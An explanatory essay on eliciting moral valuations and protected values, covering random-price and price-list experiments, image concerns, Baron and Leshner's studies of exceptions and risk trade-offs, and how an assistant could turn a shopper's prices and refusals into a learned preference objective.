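Suppose Ana would eat caged eggs for any discount above 40 euros, and the computer draws a discount evenly from 0 to 100. If she names 40, she has a 60% chance of getting a deal, and a deal gains her 30 euros on average. Taking part is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 euros to her.

Now suppose that naming any price feels as bad to her as losing k euros, because she thinks decent people don't put a price on cruelty. She opts out if k is more than 18. But if the shop offers her 100 euros for certain, she gains 60 by accepting. Even if accepting feels as bad to her as naming a price, she takes the offer as long as k is below 60.

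So if k is between 18 and 60, Ana refuses to take part in the random-price method and then accepts 100 euros. Apart from k, her price is 40 in both cases, so an analyst who recorded her refusal as a price above 100, as Pincus and colleagues did in their auction, would be badly wrong. If the researchers act on only one answer in ten, taking part is worth just 1.80 euros to her, and even a slight distaste would keep her out.

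A fixed cost like k can make Ana opt out, but it doesn't make her lie. Once she has decided to name a price, she pays k whatever number she picks, so she might as well say 40. Her number changes if she feels that a better person would ask for more. Say that each euro she adds to her price gives her satisfaction worth s euros. Overstating her price by e costs her e²/(2R) on average, where R is the width of the price range, and a probability p of carrying out her answer reduces that to p·e²/(2R). She therefore maximises

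s·e − p·e²/(2R)

which gives e = s·R/p. If s is 10 cents and R is 100 euros, she says 50 when p is 1 and 60 when p is 1/2. When p is 1/10 she would like to say 140, which is above the highest possible discount, so she refuses everything. The same mild sense of duty can produce a small exaggeration or what looks like a sacred value, depending on how often the researchers pay.

### Posing as someone with no price

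Reputation has similar effects. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, model people who care about outcomes and about what others (or they themselves, later on) will conclude about their character. In simplified notation, a person's payoff is

(w − c)·a + μ·(what observers infer about w)

Here w is how much the moral option is worth to the person in euros, c is the money they give up by choosing it, and μ is how strongly they care about their image. The variable a is 1 if they choose the moral option and 0 otherwise. People in this model have no sense of duty, but they can still refuse every offer on a price list.

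Suppose Ana's true price is 80 euros and a computer draws a price from the list, with all prices from 0 to 200 equally likely. To look as though she can't be bought, she has to refuse every price. This costs her nothing when the price is below 80, since she would have refused it anyway. There is a 60% chance of a higher price, in which case she gives up an average gain of 60 euros. Her expected loss is therefore 0.6 × 60 = 36 euros. If somebody offered her 200 euros for certain, refusing would cost her 120. So if a reputation for being unbuyable is worth 50 euros to her, she will refuse the whole list but take the certain 200.

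Bénabou and colleagues separate two reasons why overstating her price on a price list to look good costs an agent little money. The higher stated price might not change the outcome, and when it does, the average price she turns down is lower than the one she named. As she raises her stated price, the first effect shrinks because more of the possible draws fall between her true price and the stated one, while the second usually grows.

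A list can also discourage posing. Suppose Ana's neighbour has a true price of 120 euros, and looking as caring as the neighbour is worth 3 euros to Ana. If both get a single offer of 82 euros, the neighbour will refuse, and Ana can do the same at a cost of only 2 euros. On the list she would have to name at least 120, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4 euros. That is more than the 3 euros she would gain, so she gives her true price. The model therefore predicts that more people will choose the moral option with a single certain offer than on a list when image concerns are weak, and fewer when they are strong.

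This is consistent with Chen and Schonger's theorem that people who care only about outcomes ignore the probability that their choice will be carried out. The theorem allows people to care about what others think, as long as others judge them by what actually happens. If the researchers shred Ana's envelope, nobody admires her for what was inside, so her reputation is part of the outcome. If observers see her answer whether or not it takes effect, she gets the full reputation but has to follow through only some of the time. Bénabou and colleagues note that carrying out a decision with probability p affects behaviour in the same way as dividing μ by p.

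### A life or 100 euros

To test the model, Bénabou and colleagues gave 697 people in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a 350-euro donation to a charity in India. The donation would treat five tuberculosis patients and, by the researchers' calculation, save one life on average. Some participants chose between the donation and 100 euros. The others filled in a price list with amounts from 0 to 200 euros.

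In the low-visibility version, a randomly chosen participant handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so even the researchers couldn't connect a choice to a person. In the high-visibility version, people knew beforehand that they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how prosocial it was. These were the shares who preferred saving a life to taking 100 euros:

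| | Single offer of 100 euros | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 59% | 48% |
| High visibility | 63% | 72% |

The order reverses, as the model predicts, but each half of the reversal is only weakly significant (p = 0.065 and 0.070). The evidence is stronger for the more general claim that an audience affects responses to a list more than responses to a single offer. Visibility raised the share by 24 percentage points on the list and by only 4 with the single offer, a difference significant at the 1% level.

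As a check, another 366 people chose between money and a voucher for merchandise such as university sweatshirts, a choice that presumably reveals little about their morals. When the alternative was 10 euros, 30% chose the voucher in a list of choices and 25% chose it in a single choice, which isn't a significant difference. So the list format probably doesn't explain the main result, although the voucher experiment was online and had much smaller stakes.

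The choice of 100 euros raises a difficulty because prices on the list also averaged 100, and refusing a whole list costs at least as much on average as refusing its average price for certain. For someone whose true price is 80 euros, for example, refusing the list costs 36 euros on average, while refusing a certain 100 euros costs 20. In the strict two-type version of the model, the list should therefore not have produced more donations at 100 euros, even with an audience. Perhaps people thought they could look good without refusing every price. Naming a price of 100 euros instead of 80 costs them only about 1 euro on average.

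The work came out as a discussion paper in 2023, according to RePEc's list of publications by co-author Luca Henkel, and the latest version dates from September 2024. It doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

On the list, 26.4% of people refused even 200 euros when nobody would know, and 43.8% refused when they had to face the committee. At least some of those who refused in front of the committee must therefore have had a price. Bénabou and colleagues treat 26.4% as an upper limit on the share of people who truly have none, because some of those who refused in private would presumably have accepted a larger sum.

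Even the private figure may partly reflect self-image. The researchers carried out the choices of only one pair per session, or about one participant in ten. For someone with a price of 80, this reduces the expected cost of posing as unbuyable from 36 euros to less than 4, a small sum to pay for thinking of oneself as a person who would always save the life.

### Varying probability and visibility

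Researchers can look for both distortions by changing how likely an answer is to take effect and who will see it. Suppose Ana's true price is 40 euros, prices run from 0 to 100, and duty is worth 2 cents to her for each euro she adds to her price. When others see her answer, the admiration is worth another 3 cents. Using the formula from before, e = s·R/p, she would name these prices:

| | Always carried out | Carried out one time in ten |
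|---|---|---|
| Private | 42 | 60 |
| Seen by others | 45 | 90 |

In private, her price rises as the answer becomes less likely to count, and with an audience it rises much more. Researchers can correct the private prices. Going from p = 1 to p = 1/10 raises 1/p by 9 and her price by 18 euros, so each unit of 1/p adds 2 euros. Subtracting 2 from her price of 42 at p = 1 gives her true price of 40. This works only if duty adds a constant amount per euro, and nobody knows whether it does. With a third probability, researchers could at least check whether the prices lie on a straight line in 1/p.

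In a real experiment, each person should see only one of the four conditions. Chen and Schonger point out that people who face both probabilities may infer that they are supposed to give more in one of them. The rest of the design should deal with the problems that came up in the earlier experiments:

- In the private conditions, the researchers destroy any answers they don't carry out, and show people beforehand how they will do it. In the visible conditions, observers see every answer.
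- They vary what happens when an answer doesn't count, so that they can recognise people who are aiming for a particular expected outcome.
- They ask people how likely they think their answer is to take effect. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that only about 30% of people understood that a "hypothetical" payment meant no payment at all.
- They give some people a single certain offer instead of a list, and give others the same task with a morally neutral good.

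When about half of people choose the moral option, researchers need roughly 390 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between them. Bénabou and colleagues had fewer than 180 per group, so their borderline p-values aren't surprising.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Prices are the same in all four conditions and depend on the amount of harm | People care mainly about outcomes, and the method is working |
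| The same share refuses every price in all four conditions | Strict rules, or true prices above the highest offer |
| Prices are higher when answers are unlikely to count, even in private | Duty attached to the answer, or self-image |
| Prices are higher when others are watching, especially if answers are unlikely to count | Concern for reputation |
| People refuse to name a price but accept a certain offer, even in private | A moral cost of naming a price, or self-image |
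| The effect of probability changes direction with what happens when an answer doesn't count | A wish to reach a particular expected outcome |
| The same differences appear for the neutral good | Confusion or inattention |

These results describe groups, and Ana's assistant can't put her in two groups at once. It can still avoid the worst conditions by asking her in private and always acting on her answer. Whether it should use a list or a single offer depends on what is distorting her answers. If she mostly wants to think well of herself, a private list is better under the model of Bénabou and colleagues, because overstating slightly how much she cares costs her more with a list. If she objects to naming prices, a single offer is better. The assistant could try both methods on different orders and treat the gap between the answers as uncertainty about her price.

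Ana may also refuse every amount the assistant can afford, even when the offer is private and certain to be carried out. Then neither the probability nor the audience explains her refusal, but she might have a price just above the highest offer, or no price at all.

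## Estimating the strength of a value that is not for sale

If Ana refuses every sum in private, even when the assistant is certain to act on her answer, a bigger offer probably won't help. But she may still be willing to discuss exceptions, small risks and conflicts between her moral values, and her answers can put bounds on how much the hens matter to her. Exceptions are a good place to start, because a single one shows that her refusal isn't absolute.

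### Looking for exceptions

Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to test how firmly people hold protected values, which are values they say they wouldn't trade for any gain. In the first, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions. The share who called an action unacceptable however great the benefits averaged 57%, and ranged from 28% (eating tuna when fishing boats kill many dolphins) to 90% (a company dumping its trash in a river). Leshner then asked the students to imagine benefits that would justify these actions. They could do so for about half of their absolute answers, but withdrew only 10% of them.

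These students had only two possible answers. In the second experiment, 50 people online had a longer list. They still said 38% of the time that they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. But 28% of the time they said that it was unacceptable as a general rule, with exceptions if we are sure enough. The assistant should offer Ana that second answer before it treats her "no" as absolute.

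The third experiment combined the longer list with a challenge. The 44 people who faced a challenge found counterexamples to 34% of the values that the researchers questioned. They gave up the absolute answer 40% of the time when they found a counterexample and 5% of the time when they didn't. The overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, partly because some other answers became more absolute.

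The fourth has the best comparison. Its 63 participants judged eight actions twice, and in between, some of them looked for counterexamples to four of the eight. Protected answers on those four fell from 48% to 34%, while on the other four they went from 46% to 47%, so repetition alone doesn't explain the fall. Thinking about exceptions to one rule also doesn't seem to weaken others, so the assistant would have to ask about each of Ana's commitments separately. However, the instructions hinted that people could imagine such benefits if they tried, and some participants may have just gone along with the hint.

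The assistant might ask Ana whether she would buy caged eggs if the money she saved got a hundred other hens out of cages. If she says yes, she has made an exception but hasn't put a monetary value on the hens' welfare. In the fourth experiment, 20 of the 33 counterexamples people gave to their protected values also involved giving up something to save more of the same thing, such as sacrificing some species to save more species.

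### Setting two commitments against each other

Another way to test a refusal is to confront Ana with two things she says she would never give up. In Baron and Leshner's fifth experiment, 52 people imagined being the American president and having to cut government programmes, such as famine relief in Africa or the enforcement of laws against sweatshops. The researchers could compare protected and unprotected programmes for 32 of the participants.

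When both programmes were protected, people gave one of them priority in 53% of cases and preferred to cut some of each in 35%. The figures for unprotected programmes, 57% and 45%, were not significantly different. People said that either cut would be morally wrong in only 7% of the protected cases. They were more likely to deny the problem, saying in 23% of the protected cases and 12% of the others that such choices can always be avoided. If Ana says this, the assistant needs a more concrete conflict, such as a shop whose only cage-free eggs come from a farm that employs children.

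Her choice would show which commitment weighs more in that case. To learn how much more, the assistant has to vary the amounts, and it can begin with the amount of harm or its probability.

### Shrinking the harm

In the sixth experiment, 49 people imagined that they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from cheaper wheat in America to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. The harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several wild species. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected when someone said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, people approved the wheat in these shares of cases:

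| Chance of the harm | Protected value | No protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.5% | 34% |

If a harm had infinite weight, even a tiny chance of it would be infinitely bad, so nobody with a protected value should have approved the wheat for a finite benefit. But in 57% of the protected cases people refused even the smallest risk, so the method wouldn't give an upper bound on the weight for them. People's opinions may also be less consistent than the steady decline suggests, because the program made them redo their answers if they rated the worse of two options higher.

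The seventh experiment varied the number of harms, from 1 to 125, as well as the probability. The 29 people who had both protected and unprotected values responded to both changes, and the size of the response didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of value. This counts against the idea that people with protected values don't care about quantity.

Small risks can give a weight in euros. Suppose a new supplier would save Ana 50 euros a year, but there is a small chance p that her switch will put a flock of 1,000 hens in cages for a year. Let H be how bad that would be for her, in euros. (This p is the chance of the harm. The chance that the assistant carries out her answer is a separate matter.) Under expected utility theory, she accepts when

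p · H ≤ 50, or H ≤ 50/p

If she accepts a chance of 1 in 100,000, H is at most 5 million euros. If she refuses a chance of 1 in 1,000, H is at least 50,000 euros. These two answers would bound the weight even though she has never agreed to sell anybody's freedom from a cage. The assistant can narrow the range by asking about a chance of 1 in 10,000, which she should accept if H is below 500,000 euros and refuse if it is above.

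But suppose Ana treats any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, a possibility that Baron and Leshner raise. She would then accept a chance of 1 in 100,000 even if H were infinite. The assistant could no longer infer the upper bound of 5 million and would know only that H is at least 50,000.

The assistant can check for this by shrinking the benefit. If H is at least 50,000, a risk of 1 in 100,000 is equivalent to losing at least 50 cents on average, so Ana should refuse it for a saving of 10 cents. If she accepts, she is probably ignoring the risk. The assistant could also ask about a policy, which turns the small risk into a frequency. If 100,000 households switched supplier on the same terms, on average one flock would end up in cages, and the households would together save 5 million euros. If Ana rejected that policy after accepting the risk for herself, this would suggest that she had rounded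 the risk to zero, although she may also care less about other people's savings than her own.

The lower bound can fail too. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a study of how much life expectancy people would give up to avoid a cancer treatment that might cause impotence. Their answers were the same whether the chance was 40% or 80%. If Ana is just as alarmed by 1 in 1,000 as she would be by 1 in 100, her refusal shows only that H is at least 5,000.

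Scaling up from small amounts of harm is also risky, because the total people will pay rises so little with the amount of harm removed. In Baron's example, someone would pay 10 dollars a unit to remove 12 units of risk, 25 dollars a unit to remove 4 and, if the pattern continues, about 156 dollars a unit to remove 0.44. An assistant that measured how much weight Ana gives to a handful of hens and multiplied it by a million could therefore vastly overstate the weight she gives to the larger number.

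How the assistant asks also matters. In *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, a small study in an undergraduate journal, Poliquin gave 76 people both yes-or-no offers and open questions that asked them to fill in an acceptable amount. People gave up protected values in 17% of cases with the offers but only 3% with the open questions, perhaps because the open questions reminded them that they could answer "never". The few people with protected values who did fill in amounts also didn't raise them any more steeply when the harm grew sevenfold than when it grew by two thirds. Yes-or-no offers therefore seem better for Ana.

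Finally, H includes whatever Ana feels about having caused the harm herself. Baron and Leshner suggest asking people to imagine that the same outcome had a natural cause. Suppose a storm would force the flock into cages. If Ana would pay much less to prevent this than her answers about the supplier imply, most of H comes from her rule about her own acts.

### Trading like for like

People who won't exchange a moral value for money may still exchange it for another moral value, or for more of the same one. If Ana finds a change Δ1 in one value exactly as important as a change Δ2 in another, then in the simple model

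w1·Δ1 = w2·Δ2, so w1/w2 = Δ2/Δ1

Suppose Ana helps a charity spend a fixed grant, which could either keep 100 hens out of cages for a year or prevent some carbon emissions. If she is indifferent between the two when the emissions come to 20 tonnes, one hen counts as much as a fifth of a tonne. If she would also pay 30 euros to prevent a tonne, the assistant can work out a price of 6 euros per hen. The ratio comes from a comparison Ana was willing to make, but the price also requires assuming that she would accept the whole chain of exchanges, and her refusal to sell gives some reason to doubt that.

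The dam dilemma, in which opening a dam wipes out some species of fish but saves 20 others, is a trade within a single value. If Ana would sacrifice at most 2 species, a species she destroys weighs ten times as much to her as one she fails to save. If she would sacrifice up to 18, the ratio is about 1.1.

This ratio may depend heavily on the form of the question. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students this dilemma and two similar ones about refugees and forests. Half the students read an example in which the act did a tenth of the harm it prevented, then named the largest loss they would cause. The other half said whether they would cause each of five losses, from 10% to 90% of the harm prevented.

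Students with protected values accepted smaller losses than other students when they had to name a number, but larger losses when they answered yes or no. The pattern appeared in all three dilemmas but was statistically reliable in only two, perhaps because so many students had a protected value in the refugee case.

Bartels and Medin think the open question makes people focus on whether to act at all, while a series of offers implies that some trade-off is acceptable and makes them focus on the net benefit. They borrow an analogy from Daniel Kahneman, in which someone may be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, once they decide to sell, insist on the best price out of respect for it. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure attention. A student who would open the dam at every number also gets the highest score for sensitivity to quantity, even if the number didn't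 affect the answer. In Ana's case, the assistant should ask in both forms and treat the gap between the answers as uncertainty about the ratio.

There is better evidence that people can make moral trade-offs consistently. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how a country should end a war. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and so save soldiers on both sides. One scenario had five options, ranging from sparing all the civilians and letting 6 million soldiers die to killing 4 million civilians and losing almost no soldiers. Each person judged 21 scenarios, in which each civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then judged the same scenarios with a different account of who had been willing to take part in the war.

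71% of people chose a compromise at least once. Guzmán and colleagues tested these judgements against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which checks whether a set of choices could come from a single ranking of the options. Suppose someone could save 7 million soldiers and no civilians, but chooses to save 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. In another scenario, the same person could save 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians, but chooses to save 6 million soldiers and no civilians. If more survivors are better, the first choice implies that saving 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians is better than saving 6 million soldiers alone, and the second implies the reverse.

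A person could commit up to 152 such violations over the 21 scenarios. Simulated people who chose at random had a median of 61. When neither the soldiers nor the civilians were willing participants, 71% of the real people had none. Among those who made compromises, 59% had none. It would be very hard to avoid violations by remembering earlier answers and reasoning from them, so people were probably applying a fairly stable set of weights.

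Guzmán and colleagues estimated these weights for the average response. If c is the number of civilians who survive and s the number of soldiers, their formula for how right an outcome seems is close to

v = √(α·c) + √((1 − α)·s)

where α is the weight on civilians. Dividing the value of one more civilian by the value of one more soldier gives the trade-off rate:

soldiers per civilian = √(α/(1 − α)) · √(s/c)

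When nobody was willing, α was 0.61, which means that one civilian counts as much as 1.25 soldiers if equal numbers of each survive. When the soldiers had volunteered, α rose to 0.80 and a civilian counted as much as 2 soldiers. When the civilians had supported the war, the two counted about equally. The rate also doubles when four times as many soldiers as civilians survive. The weights are orderly but not fixed, so an assistant that measured Ana's rate in one situation couldn't safely use it in a very different one.

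Some people still refused to trade. In the version where nobody was willing, 14% spared every civilian in all 21 scenarios, and this rose to 36% when the soldiers were volunteers. These people pass the consistency test automatically, and their answers show only that they value a civilian at least as much as 7 soldiers. A refusal of money gives the same kind of one-sided bound. The scenarios were also imaginary, and the researchers asked what felt right, which may differ from what people would do.

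### Asking what someone would sacrifice

If Ana won't make any of these comparisons, the assistant can ask how much she would sacrifice for hens. Researchers who study violent conflict ask a similar question. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, 30 men in Barcelona rated their willingness to fight and die for various values on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.61 for values they refused to trade for any material incentive and 3.8 for the others.

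The gap probably overstates what we can infer from refusal alone, because the researchers compared each man's six most important sacred values with six other values chosen at random. Ratings so close to the maximum also can't show which of two sacred values matters more. The researchers had planned to tell some participants that their peers were more willing to fight, but had to drop this comparison because the ratings for most of the sacred values had no room to rise.

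Other people's opinions can also affect ratings. When the researchers falsely told the men that other Pakistanis in Barcelona were less willing to fight and die for a value, the men lowered their own ratings, for sacred values as well as ordinary ones. Yet when the researchers reached 18 of the men six months later, those men still treated nearly the same values as sacred. Willingness to fight may therefore be a poor measure of how committed someone is to the value itself.

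For Ana, hours would be more useful than ratings. If she already spends four hours a month at a hen rescue and would spend two on a climate campaign, the assistant has some evidence about how she ranks the two causes, though she may just enjoy the rescue more. The assistant should be cautious about converting the hours into euros. In one of Baron's experiments, people traded travel time against the price of CD players and televisions. Their average answers implied that an hour was worth about 16 dollars in one question and 76 in another, depending on the product's price and whether they had to answer in time or money.

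Guilt and speed are even harder to interpret. Poliquin found that people expected to feel slightly less guilty about a trade as the compensation rose, but only if they had no protected values. People who had a protected value and decided by a moral rule also found the decision easier. If Ana answers immediately, the assistant may have learned that she has a rule, but not how much it would take to outweigh it.

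### Does the questioning create the trade-off?

Ana may never have compared hens with carbon or with a one-in-100,000 risk before the assistant asked, so its questions may have produced the rate it reports as hers.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1993) rejects cost-benefit analysis partly because it ignores how people may value endangered species as "unique and irreplaceable higher goods", with norms that forbid certain trade-offs against lower ones (quoted in Baron and Leshner). On this view, Ana's refusal is part of how she values hens, so if the assistant talks her out of it, it changes what it was trying to measure. Aldred describes a wider group of writers who argue that treating something as a commodity when it isn't one is misleading at best and harmful at worst. In *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, Herlitz (2025) argues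 that in many such analyses neither of two benefits is better than the other, yet they aren't equally good. If that is true of hens and money, a single exchange rate between them would be falsely precise.

Some psychologists have a separate reason for doubt. According to Poliquin, they think people construct their preferences while answering rather than recalling them, because the answers depend on the measurement method. Several results above fit this view. Bartels and Medin reversed the effect of protected values by changing the form of the question. Guzmán and colleagues believe that the mind builds a temporary ranking for each dilemma. In Baron and Leshner's seventh experiment, people with protected values accepted 36% of the risky policies if they judged those first, but 18% if they had first answered general questions about which harms were ever acceptable.

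Baron and Leshner agree that people construct their values, in the sense that values result from thought, as concepts do. For them, what matters is whether the thinking was any good. If Ana said "never" without considering any exceptions, that answer was as much a product of the question as a later one would be, and less well considered. Their third experiment gives this some support. If people had merely given in to pressure, those who found no counterexample should have given in about as often as those who did. In fact, they rarely changed their answers. (People who were already wavering may have looked harder for counterexamples, so the comparison isn't conclusive.)

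Poliquin reports another reply, from the psychologist Jane Beattie. If two methods give different answers, people may still have a stable preference that each method distorts in its own way. The consistency that Guzmán and colleagues found within each version of the war dilemma makes this more plausible, but that consistency could equally come from a ranking that people made up at the start and kept until the end.

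I think these replies answer the psychological objection better than Anderson's.

In the fourth experiment, people kept 16 of their absolute answers even after finding a counterexample. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have thought that sacrificing some species to save others doesn't make it acceptable to sell one. If Ana takes that position, the assistant should record it and not keep asking until she gives in.

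To check whether the rates Ana does give last, the assistant should wait several weeks and then ask again with different numbers, without reminding her of her earlier answers. Asking "are you sure?" immediately isn't enough. In the larger of their two kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues had people confirm each choice before moving on, and people went back less than 2% of the time. Yet their answers on the controversial pairs varied when those pairs came up again. Keswani and colleagues, in their paper on active learning, also warn that a person's first few choices can be unstable, so the assistant should give Ana some practice questions before measuring anything.

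People's answers normally drift somewhat even when nobody challenges them. In the kidney study with 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person's answers agreed less as the time between sessions grew. The assistant should therefore compare any change in Ana's answers about hens with the change in her answers about a value it never challenged. If only her answers about hens change, and she then goes back to refusing everything, the assistant's questions probably had only a temporary effect.

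Ana might still reject a rate that lasts if she saw it written down. Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would accept an extrapolation from small harms to large ones, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. Ana's answers about the charity imply 6 euros per hen, while her answers about the supplier imply at least 50, if every hen in the flock counts equally. The assistant can show her both figures, explain where they came from, and let her change any answer or reject the whole calculation.

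Baron tested a procedure like this with 58 people who compared health conditions, such as blindness in one eye and total blindness. In one version, they said how many days of a worse condition would be as bad as 100 days of a milder one. At first, their answers to three related questions were typically inconsistent by a factor of about 2.8. When they saw the three questions together and answered again, the factor fell to 1.9. When they also saw a consistent set of answers, which they were free to ignore, it fell to 1.5.

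People may accept a suggested number just because a computer offers it, as the men in Barcelona moved towards false ratings from their peers. To test this, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to some deception, then show some of them their own inferred rate and others a rate ten times too high. If both groups endorse the rate they see equally often, endorsement is poor evidence that the rate is theirs.

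Ana might stand by her comparison of hens with carbon but reject the price of 6 euros, in which case the assistant can keep the ratio and drop the price. Or she might accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 but insist that she would never knowingly put the flock in cages, even for 5 million euros. The assistant then knows which risks she will let it take, but still has no price for a harm that is certain.

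## Turning prices, answers and refusals into a learned objective

By this stage the assistant may have a year of Ana's receipts, some prices she has named, her answers about small risks and charities, and a refusal. To shop for her, it needs an objective, a rule that scores every possible order so it can pick the best one. The records don't determine that rule, because someone still has to decide what each record is evidence of. With refusals, that decision can reverse the result.

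### Why choices are not enough

Suppose Ana has paid 2 euros extra for uncaged eggs every week for a year. In the simple model w1 is then at least 2, but only if she buys what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation. The other is a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and at least four pairs fit Ana's:

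- She values uncaged eggs at 3 euros and chooses sensibly.
- She doesn't care about anything and buys these eggs out of habit.
- Her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does, and she always achieves it.
- She likes cages and dislikes having money, but she always picks the option she likes least.

Any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. So neither more receipts nor the ability to predict every purchase Ana will ever make would settle which reward function is hers. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

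A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that this doesn't help. The second and third pairs need little more than a description of what Ana does, so they are close to the minimum. The fourth is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. The sensible pair is probably longer than the minimum, since it has to include details such as how far a default setting or an irrelevant number sways her. (They argue for this last step informally, and the other results hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.)

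They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which observation can't supply. Asking Ana doesn't remove the need for them, because her answers are behaviour too. If she names 3 euros under the random-price method, the assistant can infer a limit of 3 only by assuming that she understood the rules and answered in her own interest. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest the more general assumption that people make good use of limited time and attention. This would make the fourth pair implausible, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. It would also explain why Ana might leave a default unchanged even though she cares about hens.

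### Why rankings are not enough

Developers usually train language models on comparisons, in which a labeler picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to give responses like the one picked. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

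Suppose model A gives better medical advice than model B, while model B writes better recipes. One developer cares more about medicine and prefers A, and another cares more about recipes and prefers B. Both would label every pair of responses identically, because they agree on which medical answer is better and which recipe is better. The algorithm receives the same data from both developers, so it has to choose the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. More data wouldn't help, because each comparison is between responses to a single prompt.

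The proof doesn't apply to choice experiments, where a single comparison can involve a trade-off between hens and the climate. A developer could likewise compare whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum think that might take weeks.

The usual workaround is the Bradley–Terry model, which infers the strength of a preference from how often people express it:

P(first response beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^(r2 − r1))

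Here r1 and r2 are the scores of the two responses. If people choose the first response 73% of the time, its score is 1 higher than the second's, and if they choose it 95% of the time, its score is about 3 higher. But nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula counts the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people prefer one response to the other.

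Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked for prices. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses and stated the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one. The labelers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. If w is the stated price of moving from response y to response y′, the training looks for scores r that minimise

Σ (r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

so that the difference between two scores comes as close as possible to the price.

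The payments were hypothetical, and some labels were multiples of a reference improvement rather than prices. The labelers earned about 15 dollars an hour, with bonuses for "congruence", which apparently meant agreement with other labelers. Such bonuses don't reliably reward honesty. Hypothetical bias could change which model comes out best if people exaggerated more about medical errors than about style, but not if it inflated every price by the same factor, such as 1.35.

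In one experiment, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say directly which they preferred. Training on prices favoured a model the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because a tie counts as a success for both. In a simulation where the labels were exact, training on prices produced a 50% higher average score.

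Results with real labels and ordinary training were more modest. The two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time with prices and 51.1% with comparisons. When the researchers weighted each case by its importance, as rated by Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prices led 49.0% to 46.0%. Comparisons led 66.7% to 55.6% on matters of style. We would expect this pattern if prices direct the training towards important cases, but Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures.

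The method cannot accommodate a labeler who won't name a price. The proof that it finds the best model assumes continuity, which rules out strict priority. Suppose Ana prefers uncaged eggs and 1 euro to uncaged eggs alone, and prefers either of these to caged eggs and 1 euro. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst options to be exactly as good to her as the middle one. If she gives hens strict priority over money, no such gamble exists, because any chance of caged eggs outweighs the extra euro.

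### Five answers and a decision

When several people price the same change, minimising the squared error gives the mean of their prices, so one extreme price can dominate it. Suppose Ana and four neighbours order groceries together. Each is privately asked for the smallest yearly saving, up to 100 euros, for which they would accept a switch to caged eggs. The neighbours say 10, 20, 30 and 40 euros, and Ana refuses even 100. A supplier then proposes a switch that would save each of them 35 euros.

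| Treatment of Ana's refusal | Estimated cost per person | Switch for 35 euros each? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Mean of 25 | Yes |
| Count it as 100 | Mean of 40 | No |
| Count it as at least 100 | Mean of at least 40 | No |
| Take it as infinite | Infinite mean | No, and not for any other sum |
| Keep it and use the median | Median of 30 | Yes |
| Treat it as a constraint or strict priority for the group | No single figure | No, and not for any other sum |
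| Record it in words | No single figure | The group has to discuss it |

If we drop Ana's refusal, we assume that she is like her neighbours on average, although refusing 100 euros suggests that she isn't. Dropping it would make sense if her refusal had nothing to do with hens, for example because she had misunderstood the question.

Counting the refusal as 100 makes the result depend on the highest offer the researcher chose. If the offers had stopped at 50, the mean would have been 30 and the group would have switched. If they had stopped at 75, the mean would have been exactly 35.

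Ana's answers show only that her price is at least 100 euros, provided that she has a price. The five people together need at least 200 euros and would save only 175, so the group should refuse however high her price is. But if the supplier offered 45 euros each, the total would be 225, and the switch would be worthwhile only if Ana's price were below 125, which the data can't show.

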